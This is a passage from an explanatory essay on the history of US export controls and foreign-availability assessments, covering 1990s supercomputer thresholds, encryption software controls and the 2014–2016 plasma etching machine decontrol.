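GAO also criticised Commerce for being reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department disputed. Commerce denied this, but GAO pointed to the delays. Officials said that Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The two departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read its files on site, but Defense said it lacked the staff for that and wanted photocopies. The dispute affected outcomes because exporters still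 needed a licence while the departments argued. Congress later added the penalty for missed deadlines, although Defense had warned that it could lift controls on strategic goods before anyone had analysed them properly.

Only ten of the 35 assessments came from industry submissions, and seven of those ten began after March 1987. Company officials told GAO that firms would not use the procedure much unless it led to decontrol.

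Commerce made a foreign-availability finding on personal computers in 1989, but by 2002 the procedure had fallen into disuse in at least one important field. In its report that year on China's chip industry, GAO found that the government had not completed a foreign-availability analysis of chipmaking equipment since 1987. Officials were trying to keep China about two generations behind the leading chipmakers, and they approved most licence applications. GAO concluded that they had no sound analytical basis for these decisions and recommended that Commerce carry out availability assessments. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments replied that their policy was well founded and that GAO had misunderstood its goal. The 1988 audit had criticised Commerce for being slow to lift controls on goods available abroad, while the 2002 report was prompted by worries that too much technology was reaching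 China. An availability assessment would have been useful to both sides, because it could have shown which machines China could and could not get elsewhere. In 2007 GAO was still telling Congress that Commerce had not properly assessed how well its controls worked.

BIS's guidance page lists only one assessment, conducted in 2014 and 2015 on plasma etching machines. The page doesn't include BIS's 2009 finding on five-axis machine tools, perhaps because BIS reached it through a different kind of study. In its 2026 notice, BIS estimates that it will receive two submissions a year, each requiring 255 hours of work. BIS's *Submission for OMB Review* (2016) gives the same figures, so they look like a standing estimate rather than a count of actual claims.

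The same 2026 notice warns that restricting goods which buyers can get from uncontrollable sources damages American competitiveness and national security. Companies may have several reasons for not accepting the invitation to prove foreign availability. BIS estimates that a claim takes more than six weeks of full-time work, and the company may not be able to find out how many machines a foreign rival makes. If the claim succeeds, every other American manufacturer of the item benefits equally without doing any of the work.

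## Computers, 1989 to 2001: measuring what can be controlled

On July 18, 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that American firms could finally sell the Soviet bloc the PC/AT and a broad range of other desktop computers, because the bloc could already get them elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) lists the Apple Macintosh Plus, IBM's PS/2 and machines compatible with the AT among the models.

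As evidence, Mosbacher said the bloc had obtained personal computers made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, none of which belonged to CoCom. Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reports a similar argument from Commerce officials, who said that manufacturers in Taiwan and Singapore already sold fairly advanced machines to Soviet-bloc buyers. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members that had objected to such sales.

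Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told reporters the next day that he disagreed and warned that the decision would give the Soviet military significant capabilities that it lacked. Cheney and Mosbacher could both have been right, because an army that has bought some foreign computers may still want many more. This is why the legal test for foreign availability includes quantity. But AT-compatible machines were so cheap and plentiful that a shortage of sellers probably did not hold the Soviet army back.

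Cheney lost the argument. CoCom lifted its restrictions from 15 August, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products* reports that the final American order added laptops and more powerful PS/2 models to the products Mosbacher had announced.

A finding like this covered only one generation of machines. Commerce had decontrolled the previous generation, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985, and faster chips were already on sale. In June 1990 CoCom adopted a single measure of speed for all computers, "composite theoretical performance." Officials calculated it from a machine's hardware and expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A good desktop PC of 1998 reached about 400 MTOPS. Commerce could now decontrol all computers below a given speed at once. In the early 1990s its Office of Foreign Availability raised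 the licensing threshold for ordinary computers from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS, Tech Monitor reported.

Supercomputers had a separate, higher threshold. Above it, a buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or inspection of its usage records. By the mid-1990s the main dispute was over where to set that threshold.

### A window between two bounds

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of the question from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls on fast computers rest on three premises:

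- some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers
- some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems
- fast computers have features that let governments control them

Without the first two, a government has no reason to control computers. Without the third, it has no way to.

The authors then looked for a range of thresholds at which all three premises hold. The bottom of the range is the lower bound of controllability. Suppose U is the speed of the most powerful computer that authorities can no longer track, and F is the speed of the most powerful computer that countries of concern can make themselves or get from suppliers outside the controls. The lower bound L is whichever is higher:

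L = max(U, F)

U measures controllability and F measures foreign availability, so a threshold can be too low by either measure. In 1995 U was higher. Russia, China and India had built parallel computers, increasingly from Western chips, but the machines that Western dealers sold to ordinary businesses had overtaken them in performance.

The upper bound of the range depends on military uses. Engineers working on as many of these uses as possible were asked for the least powerful computer they could manage with. The upper bound is the lowest of these requirements above L. If the threshold is any higher, a foreign buyer can get a machine good enough for that use without a licence. Uses with requirements below L don't affect the calculation, because a determined buyer can get a suitable machine regardless of the rules.

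### What makes a computer impossible to track

Goodman and colleagues did not define "uncontrollable" precisely. They pointed out that control is a matter of degree and that people disagree about how much it is worth spending on it. They did identify the features that matter:

- A maker can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking breaks down ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
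- Large supercomputers may need liquid cooling and special power supplies, while a desktop or rack machine will run in an ordinary room.
- Many university and company departments can buy a machine that costs less than about half a million dollars, so cheaper machines have a much larger market.
- Makers of the largest machines sold them directly. Workstation makers sold through dealers and resellers, and often no single company followed a machine from the factory to its user.
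- Owners replace old machines and sell them on. One maker reckoned that customers removed half of its systems within four years.
- If a customer can add processors without the maker's help, the maker may not know how powerful the machine has become.

Ease of upgrading raised the lower bound in 1995 more than any other factor. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could import a small machine that needed no supercomputer licence and add processor boards later. Owners of Cray's CS6400 could do this while the machine was running. Both companies were confident they knew where nearly all of these machines were, but they could not know how many processors each now contained.

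Goodman and colleagues therefore treated the CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995. Neither would have counted as a commodity under the National Academies subpanel's rule, since both sold in the thousands rather than the millions, cost far too much and did not come from two countries outside CoCom. Goodman's Stanford group was looking for the point at which control stops working, which a machine reaches well before it becomes a commodity.

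They assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after the first deliveries, once enough machines are in use and a second-hand market has developed. This let them forecast the lower bound, because the machines that would set it in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995.

### The 1995 estimates

The study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. Military uses clustered at two levels above it. One group began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images, and detecting incoming threats with shipboard infrared systems. The other began at about 10,000 and included forecasting weather for military use, computing for unmanned aircraft, and simulating nuclear blasts.

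| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Start of the next group of military uses | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |

Between 1995 and 1996 the window narrows by 600 MTOPS. In 1997 the lower bound passes 7,000 and the window below the first group closes, though some uses in that group needed nearly 8,000, so the change is less abrupt than it appears in the table. Another window, slightly wider than the 1996 one, is open below 10,000. But the control now protects fewer uses, because buyers can get computers powerful enough for most of the first group. The authors expected the lower bound to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which the control would no longer protect most of the second group either.

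The width of the window is therefore a poor guide to whether a control is still worthwhile, because some window will exist as long as even one military use needs a computer faster than the lower bound, L. A better guide is which uses still need a computer faster than L, and whether any country of concern is likely to attempt them.

By that standard the control was already much weaker than during the Cold War. In 1991 the White House had justified it mainly by citing nuclear weapons and missiles, and President Bush later mentioned code-breaking too. Goodman and colleagues found that essentially all the basic uses in nuclear weapons and cryptology were now below the lower bound. Much of the Pentagon's research and design work needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and even designing the F-22 fighter did not strictly require a supercomputer.

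They offered the government several options. A threshold of 4,200 to 5,000 would control everything that was still controllable, but it would soon be out of date. A threshold of up to 7,000 would last through 1996 and lose control of very few additional military uses. It would not help exporters much at first, since makers had sold only a few tens of machines at that level. They advised against going higher for now. They also wanted a review at least once a year, because the government had tended to review the threshold only after industry complained loudly enough.

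### The thresholds the government chose

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers of supercomputers, began the first joint controls on them. The controls used a list of about ten named models rather than a published threshold, and American officials added new machines that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In June 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One theoretical operation is roughly equivalent to one floating-point operation. The threshold rose more than four-hundredfold over the next ten years.

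| Date | Threshold for countries such as Russia and China (MTOPS) | Stanford estimate of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | None |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 4,200 in 1995 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | 4,800 in 1996 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | Over 16,000 by the end of the decade |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | None |

In 1995 the threshold was about a third of the estimated lower bound. A Clinton administration report had proposed 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993, but the United States and Japan settled on 1,500. By then, workstation makers were finding that some of their products legally counted as supercomputers. A Silicon Graphics employee raised the problem with President Clinton during his first visit to Silicon Valley after the election.

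The 1996 rule, which drew heavily on the Stanford study, divided countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier (Western Europe, Japan and a few other allied countries) needed no licence for a computer of any speed. Those in the second tier, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. In the third tier, which included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, the threshold depended on the user. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, remained under a virtual embargo.

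The civilian threshold of 7,000 was at the top of the window for 1996. The military threshold of 2,000 was less than half the lower bound, so on the study's reasoning a Chinese weapons laboratory could get a machine twice as fast without permission. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000. One possible defence is that a low threshold might still prompt officials to look more closely at a sale, as Goodman and colleagues had suggested. A laboratory that has to buy second-hand may also pay more and go without the maker's support, though Goodman and colleagues thought these handicaps were small for machines designed to run for years without it.

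The exporter had to decide whether the customer was military or civilian, which was difficult in China. Licence applications fell from 459 in the 1995 fiscal year to 125 in 1997. Over roughly the same period, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. Companies also illegally sent 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

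Congress had partly reversed the policy by then. A law for the 1998 fiscal year required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave the government ten days to object. It also required Commerce to check every such machine after delivery. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but usually could not tell how its owner was using it.

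### How good the evidence was

In September 1998 GAO criticised the basis for the 1996 decision. GAO said the Stanford study had not shown empirically that computers below its lower bound were uncontrollable. The study gave only vague limits for the features that were supposed to make tracking impossible, such as a range of 200 to several thousand machines. It argued that control had become too expensive but did not estimate the cost. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study covered only American uses. The Stanford researchers replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

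GAO then applied the foreign-availability test of the 1979 Export Administration Act and, unlike the study, concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Of the three Japanese competitors, two had sold nothing to third-tier countries, and the third did not provide usable figures. One German company had made a few sales there. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, while Russia had apparently never built one faster than 2,000.

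William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told a Senate hearing that GAO had asked the wrong question (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He argued that foreign availability, meaning foreign machines with foreign parts, now made little sense as a test. American companies were selling thousands of computers in Europe and Asia, the second-hand market was flourishing, and some allied governments did not enforce American limits on resale. A Chinese buyer could get an American computer from a dealer in another country without involving a foreign manufacturer.

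Reinsch was right that the legal test misses this. A machine that the United States makes and then loses track of does not count as available, although it makes no difference to the buyer who built it. But Commerce weakened its case by dismissing foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept, because in its annual report to Congress that March it had called setting controls above the level of foreign availability "the key to effective export controls".

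The evidence for large-scale leakage was still thin. Reinsch's main figures were for sales of thousands of computers of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand of 5,000 to 10,000, and some hundreds of faster ones. These figures fit the 1995 forecast reasonably well, because companies thought tracking became impractical at about a few thousand machines, but they are not evidence that any of the machines reached a forbidden user. GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American computers in breach of the rules, and the agencies had none. That isn't very reassuring, because American embassies had inspected only 20 computers after delivery in three years, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997.

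The government also claimed that events had confirmed the forecast. In a press release reposted by Young (1998) in *HPC Report*, the Commerce and Defense Departments credited the 1995 study with correctly predicting that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the study had put the lower bound at more than twice that speed in 1995 and at 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, so the departments were checking a much weaker prediction than the one the study had made.

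GAO and Commerce also disagreed about where to begin. GAO wanted the government to establish how countries of concern would use fast computers before deciding what to control. Reinsch said the administration had started with what was controllable. He conceded that selling ordinary PCs harmed national security, since someone could design a nuclear weapon on one, but he thought there was little anyone could do about it.

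Reinsch's order makes sense for machines clearly below the lower bound, because no finding about their military value would make them easier to control. It is less convincing near the bound, where better enforcement might still work and the government needs to know whether the machines' military value justifies the expense. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risks only in June 1998, more than two years after the change. The study found that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, and the test data might let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

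Goodman and colleagues had acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They had about three months for the study and expected some errors to remain. The Pentagon's databases covered about 700 uses of fast computers but mostly recorded what people had or wanted, and they could interview only a small fraction of the users about what they needed. Scientists in countries with poor equipment might also write more efficient programs and manage with less computing power. Two years might be too long to treat a new model as controllable, because makers often made 70 to 90 per cent of its lifetime sales in that time. They also doubted whether the remaining military uses justified controls as strongly as nuclear weapons and code-breaking once had.

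Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They could still find plenty of military uses for fast computers, but it was much harder to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that controls could seriously delay. They also proposed that officials judge each machine by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. That would have dealt with hidden upgrades, but not with buyers who joined separate computers together.

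### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. In 1995 anyone could build one from workstations, standard network equipment and free software from the internet. Goodman and colleagues accepted that most clusters were uncontrollable, since none of their parts was easy to control, but left clusters out of the lower bound.

Their reason was that a cluster's combined speed exaggerates what it can do. The network linking its machines was typically ten to a hundred times worse than the internal connections of a supercomputer. This matters a great deal in weather forecasting, where the processors have to keep exchanging results, but hardly at all in some image analysis, where each computer can work on its own part of the problem and report back at the end. In the tests they cited, few programs ran much faster once a cluster had more than about a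 dozen machines. Even so, they judged that clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers could do at least an adequate job on about two-thirds of the military research and design work they examined.

MTOPS made the problem worse because it measured only theoretical speed. Two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in memory, the speed of their internal connections and the jobs they could do. No approved method existed for rating a cluster. A limit on individual machines could achieve little, as some rough arithmetic shows. By GAO's figures, a PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS. Five of them add up to just over 2,000, the military threshold for China at the time, and about 70 add up to 28,000. A cluster's real performance would be lower and depend on the task, but none of the PCs in it would need a licence.

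By the end of 2000 GAO had concluded that the control system was ineffective. Thresholds applied to individual machines, but people had built clusters from readily available components that reached up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000. GAO's conclusion is compatible with its 1998 criticism that the government had raised thresholds without enough evidence, since a government can be right that a control is failing and still have poor evidence for the new threshold it picks. In January 2001 the threshold rose to 85,000, above the speed of the clusters GAO had described, but it still applied only to single machines.

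By 2006 the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available workstations or PCs as a high-performance computer. That year the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which multiplies each processor's maximum rate of 64-bit floating-point operations by a weight and adds up the results in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.3 for non-vector processors and 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. A machine with 1,000 non-vector processors, each capable of 5 billion operations per second, scores 1.5, while one with 1,000 vector processors of the same speed scores 4.5.

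The lower weight loosened the control on machines built from mass-market chips that buyers could get anywhere. The formula also left out computers connected only by an ordinary local network, so a cluster of office PCs had no combined rating, however fast it was.

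## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software costs nothing to copy, whereas a buyer who wanted a cluster still had to pay for the computers. The software can also be sent over a telephone line or printed in a book. The United States controlled it anyway, and treated most strong encryption as a munition until the end of 1996.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that could have tried every possible key in 15 days. At that speed, finding a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), could take about 2,700 years. Special hardware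 would be much faster, but nobody can search through all possible 128-bit keys.

### From the munitions list to the Commerce list

The State Department ran the munitions list. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's review of American policy, the department's officials could take as long as they liked over a licence, refuse it on very general grounds, and ignore foreign availability. No court could review the decision. For an item on the Commerce Department's list, however, officials had to consider equivalent foreign products.

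There were exceptions for banks and for products that only checked a user's identity. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could also move to the Commerce list. The committee found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered all other encryption moved to the Commerce list, except products designed for military use. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) set out the terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters generally needed a licence for every country except Canada. For two years they could sell 56-bit products under a licence exception, but only if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without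 the user's knowledge. They had to renew this permission every six months.

The government was therefore using the control partly as a bargaining tool. The National Research Council had already identified bargaining as one of the control's two main purposes, along with delaying the spread of strong encryption. A control can serve as a bargaining tool even if foreign rivals sell the same product, as long as American companies want to export.

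### Why Clinton set foreign availability aside

Once encryption was on the Commerce list, exporters could have filed foreign-availability claims, and the industry already had long lists of foreign products. Clinton blocked such claims in the same order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). He declared that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the government could not argue about the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to.

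The encryption exemption was much stronger than a national security override because it had no expiry date and required no negotiations with foreign suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had the exemption in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations in May 2026.

Withholding an encryption product could do some good even when the target could buy a similar one elsewhere, because intelligence agencies cared about how many people used strong encryption. If an agency was listening to 1,000 people and 50 of them took the trouble to install a foreign encryption program, it could still read the other 950, unless their ordinary software started encrypting everything. The National Research Council similarly argued that two copies of a good program abroad were no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might be.

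The argument from secrecy is harder to assess. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified material. But whether a foreign product is "comparable" depends partly on whether American codebreakers can break its encryption, and the government could not reasonably publish a list of the products they can break.

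### Counting the foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began the best-known industry survey of encryption products in April 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Critics of the controls often cited the survey, but it relied mostly on brochures. When the National Research Council reviewed it, the company had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products it listed.

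The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, completed a study in 1995. Reinsch (1996) described it to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign programs, American embassies in 31 countries reported on local markets, and Commerce sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, of which only 36 replied. The study found that American companies had few serious foreign rivals in general-purpose software with encryption, such as word processors and databases. British, German and Israeli firms did compete in specialised security products. Some of the 28 programs were less secure than advertised, according to a Commerce press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market*.

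The National Research Council found similar weaknesses when it read foreign brochures and manuals. One British product accepted keys a single character long, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. But the committee saw no reason to think that specialised American products were better on average. It also cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had needed less than two hours to get into files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

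Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the industry survey at George Washington University. They posted requests for information to mailing lists, searched trade publications and the web, and counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than 56-bit DES. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, but did not report systematic tests. Part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls.

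The Commerce Department disagreed about both the quantity and the quality of foreign encryption products. *Encryption*, its Bureau of Export Administration's report on 1997, called claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate and American encryption superior "on the whole". The report relied heavily on the 1995 study, although the market was changing quickly. Two years later, the bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) repeated neither claim and acknowledged that foreign companies were continuing to develop encryption products.

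A later count suggests that foreign supply lasted. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, by asking readers of a security blog and searching app stores and websites. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free. The researchers judged quality from marketing material. Very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list. The fall from 805 foreign products in 1999 to 546 doesn't show that supply had shrunk, because both counts were lower bounds and the surveys used different search methods.

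The 1999 survey could not show that export restrictions did nothing to reduce availability, although Schneier and colleagues wrote that it had. It was a catalogue of products, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. It also counted a program with ten users the same as one with ten million. But by 1999 the surveys had made it very hard to deny that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption without dealing with an American company.

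### Disks, books and the courts

Officials could control encryption hardware in much the same way as other munitions, but they could not tell a disk with an encryption program on it from any other disk by looking at it.

Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and meant to distribute it on disks. Someone else posted it to an internet newsgroup, where people abroad could copy it. Zimmermann had said that nobody should use or download it outside the United States. Federal prosecutors began investigating him for possible export violations in 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure email.

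The State Department struggled to define what counted as an export over the internet. In a 1994 letter, it appeared to accept that someone could post encryption software online if the name of its directory changed every few minutes. A nearby public file would display the current name, with a notice that the software was for American and Canadian users only, which might have deterred only foreigners willing to obey it.

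Printed source code, the human-readable text of a program, caused more trouble. The programmer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, the lead author of the 2016 survey. The department allowed the book but not a disk containing the same code. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. The National Research Council partly defended the distinction, arguing that typing takes effort and introduces errors, and that a policy of denial relies on many small obstacles. This holds for a casual user but not for a foreign government, and a scanner removes most of the obstacle. Commerce kept the distinction when it took over encryption export controls in December 1996, but reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could scan.

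Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the whole system in February 1995. He had devised an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, post a program that used it, and discuss both at public meetings. He argued that requiring a licence for this was a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment generally forbids. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech for First Amendment purposes. (A different federal court had dismissed Karn's own lawsuit three weeks earlier.)

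Clinton's order, seven months later, contained an answer to this argument. He wrote that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed. Both sides were partly right, since a programmer can read source code to learn how a method works, and a computer can carry out the method once the code is compiled. AI model weights raise the same difficulty, though people can't read them the way they read source code.

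A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. It then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before that happened. The case put pressure on the government but did not produce a lasting appellate ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

### The mass-market note of 1998 and the American rules of 2000

Before December 1998 the Wassenaar list covered encryption of any strength, but a general exemption let members freely export mass-market software with keys of any length. The United States considered this a loophole. A German company could sell strong encryption in shops worldwide while an American one had to apply for a licence.

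At the December 1998 plenary, members replaced that exemption, for encryption, with a special cryptography note. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, they made these changes:

- products with keys of 56 bits or less came off the list
- mass-market products stayed exempt only up to 64 bits
- the mass-market exemption now covered hardware as well as software
- encryption moved down from the Sensitive List to the basic list

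The note loosened controls on weak products and tightened them on strong mass-market software. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), from the civil-liberties group GILC, warned that the tighter controls might reverse some of the recent liberalisation. American officials had persuaded other suppliers to adopt the control on mass-market software, but members kept the exemption for public-domain software, so the common list still did not cover free programs that anyone could download.

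The United States relaxed its rules at the end of 1998. Companies could now export 56-bit products without individual licences or promises about key recovery, and they could sell 128-bit products to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries. A bill in Congress went further. A supporter told a Senate hearing that it would allow exports of strong encryption as soon as equally strong foreign products were available. This would have restored a stricter form of the foreign availability test that Clinton had set aside. The bill got through committee but advanced no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

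The administration announced a much broader liberalisation in September 1999 and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single government review. People could also post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reporting after export, and licensing of sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list. The government had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the foreign public, but it still wanted to know what companies were selling and to have a say in sales to the most sensitive customers.

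### What the controls delayed

Export controls on encryption software failed against determined users. Major powers designed their own encryption, and the National Research Council accepted that some foreign targets were already using systems that were unbreakable in practice. People usually remember the controls as a failure overall, in which the software was already abroad, nobody could stop more of it from leaving, and the government eventually gave up.

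Foreign availability is a much less convincing argument against the U.S. encryption controls when applied to ordinary users. The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. Users abroad could download a separate encryption program, but most did not do so because it was less convenient than a feature already in their browser or word processor.

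The controls also weakened products inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Netscape offered its web browser as a download and in a box. The boxed version could use 128-bit keys, but the download had export-strength encryption because foreigners could reach it. Most Americans took the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American users could replace with a stronger one, but the committee expected many of them not to. Maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so companies tended to build one that would pass export review.

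Limiting keys to 40 bits weakened security in practice. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit system in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power.

The committee thought that the controls and a lack of interest were probably both responsible for the limited use of encryption. Few Americans used it either, although they were free to, which may suggest a lack of interest. But the United States is a poor comparison, because the controls had made encryption weaker there too. The FBI told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States. Commerce rejected only 20 of the 1,488 applications it received in the first nine months of the new system, but this may understate the controls' effect,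 because companies had said that under the old system they did not apply when officials warned them to expect a refusal.

Nobody has measured how long the delay was. The 40-bit agreement dates from 1992 and the main liberalisation from 2000, so eight years is a rough upper limit for the agreement's effect on new products. The delay was probably shorter, since demand was low at first and foreign companies were starting to meet it. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold software that sent the traffic of weak export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. A bank could install such products on behalf of all its customers, which removed the inconvenience that the delay depended on.

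The committee thought widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run but still recommended keeping some controls on products stronger than 56-bit, to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It recommended making 56-bit products easy to export.

 The National Research Council judged that better security for American companies was worth some loss of intelligence in the short term.

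The cost of the delay is uncertain. One set of estimates put the affected market at anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year to more than a hundred times that. The benefit is even harder to estimate, because the messages that American agencies could read only thanks to weak encryption remain secret.

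## Plasma etching machines: a control removed in 2015 and what followed

Makers of chipmaking equipment could use Part 768's foreign-availability procedure, which was closed to encryption companies. In July 2014 their trade association, SEMI, used it to challenge the control on plasma etching machines, and the control was gone by September 2016. Seven years later the United States put etching machines back on its list, with different thresholds.

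### What the machines do and why governments controlled them

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a silicon wafer. A lithography machine prints a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the material underneath. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals, which tend to etch sideways as well as down. Dry etching generally uses a plasma, a gas energised until it contains charged and highly reactive particles. Electronic Design's *Pulsed RF Power for Angstrom-Scale Processes* explains that in anisotropic etching, the downward rate greatly exceeds the sideways one. Limiting sideways etching matters more as features shrink. If two trenches are 65 nanometres apart and each widens by 30 nanometres towards the other, the wall between them is only 5 nanometres thick.

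The Wassenaar list controlled the machines under entry 3.B.1.c, which the American list copied as 3B001.c. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the entry covered anisotropic plasma dry etchers that could make features of 65 nanometres or smaller and whose results varied by no more than 10 per cent across the wafer, excluding the outer 2 millimetres. The concern was the chips they helped to make, such as flash memory, microwave chips and analogue-to-digital converters. These chips are used in radars and satellite communications as well as mobile phone networks. An American company needed a licence to sell such a machine to China.

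The entry had no lower size limit, so it controlled a machine that could only just reach 65 nanometres in the same way as the best machine on the market.

### The claim and the assessment

SEMI filed its claim on 16 July 2014, after years of discussions. It argued that Chinese companies already made comparable machines in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. In a statement carried in Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI Wins Semiconductor Etch Equipment Export Control Ruling*, SEMI credited the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, one of its members, with helping to validate the claim. Foreign manufacturers had been less forthcoming in the 1980s. AMEC's motive isn't obvious, since removing the control would make it easier for American rivals to sell in its home market. It may have welcomed official confirmation that its machines were comparable.

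BIS judged the evidence sufficient and opened an assessment on 8 September. SEMI called it the first of its kind in more than 20 years. BIS gave the public 15 days to comment and asked for model names, production and sales figures, tests of any Chinese machines that had reached the United States, and estimates of what the control cost American companies.

BIS officials then met other agencies, consulted exporters and travelled to China, where they visited a company that made etching machines meeting the entry's parameters and a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) that was using a Chinese-made etching machine. The foundry's use of the machine was better evidence than the brochures used in the encryption surveys, because a chip factory loses money if a machine ruins its wafers.

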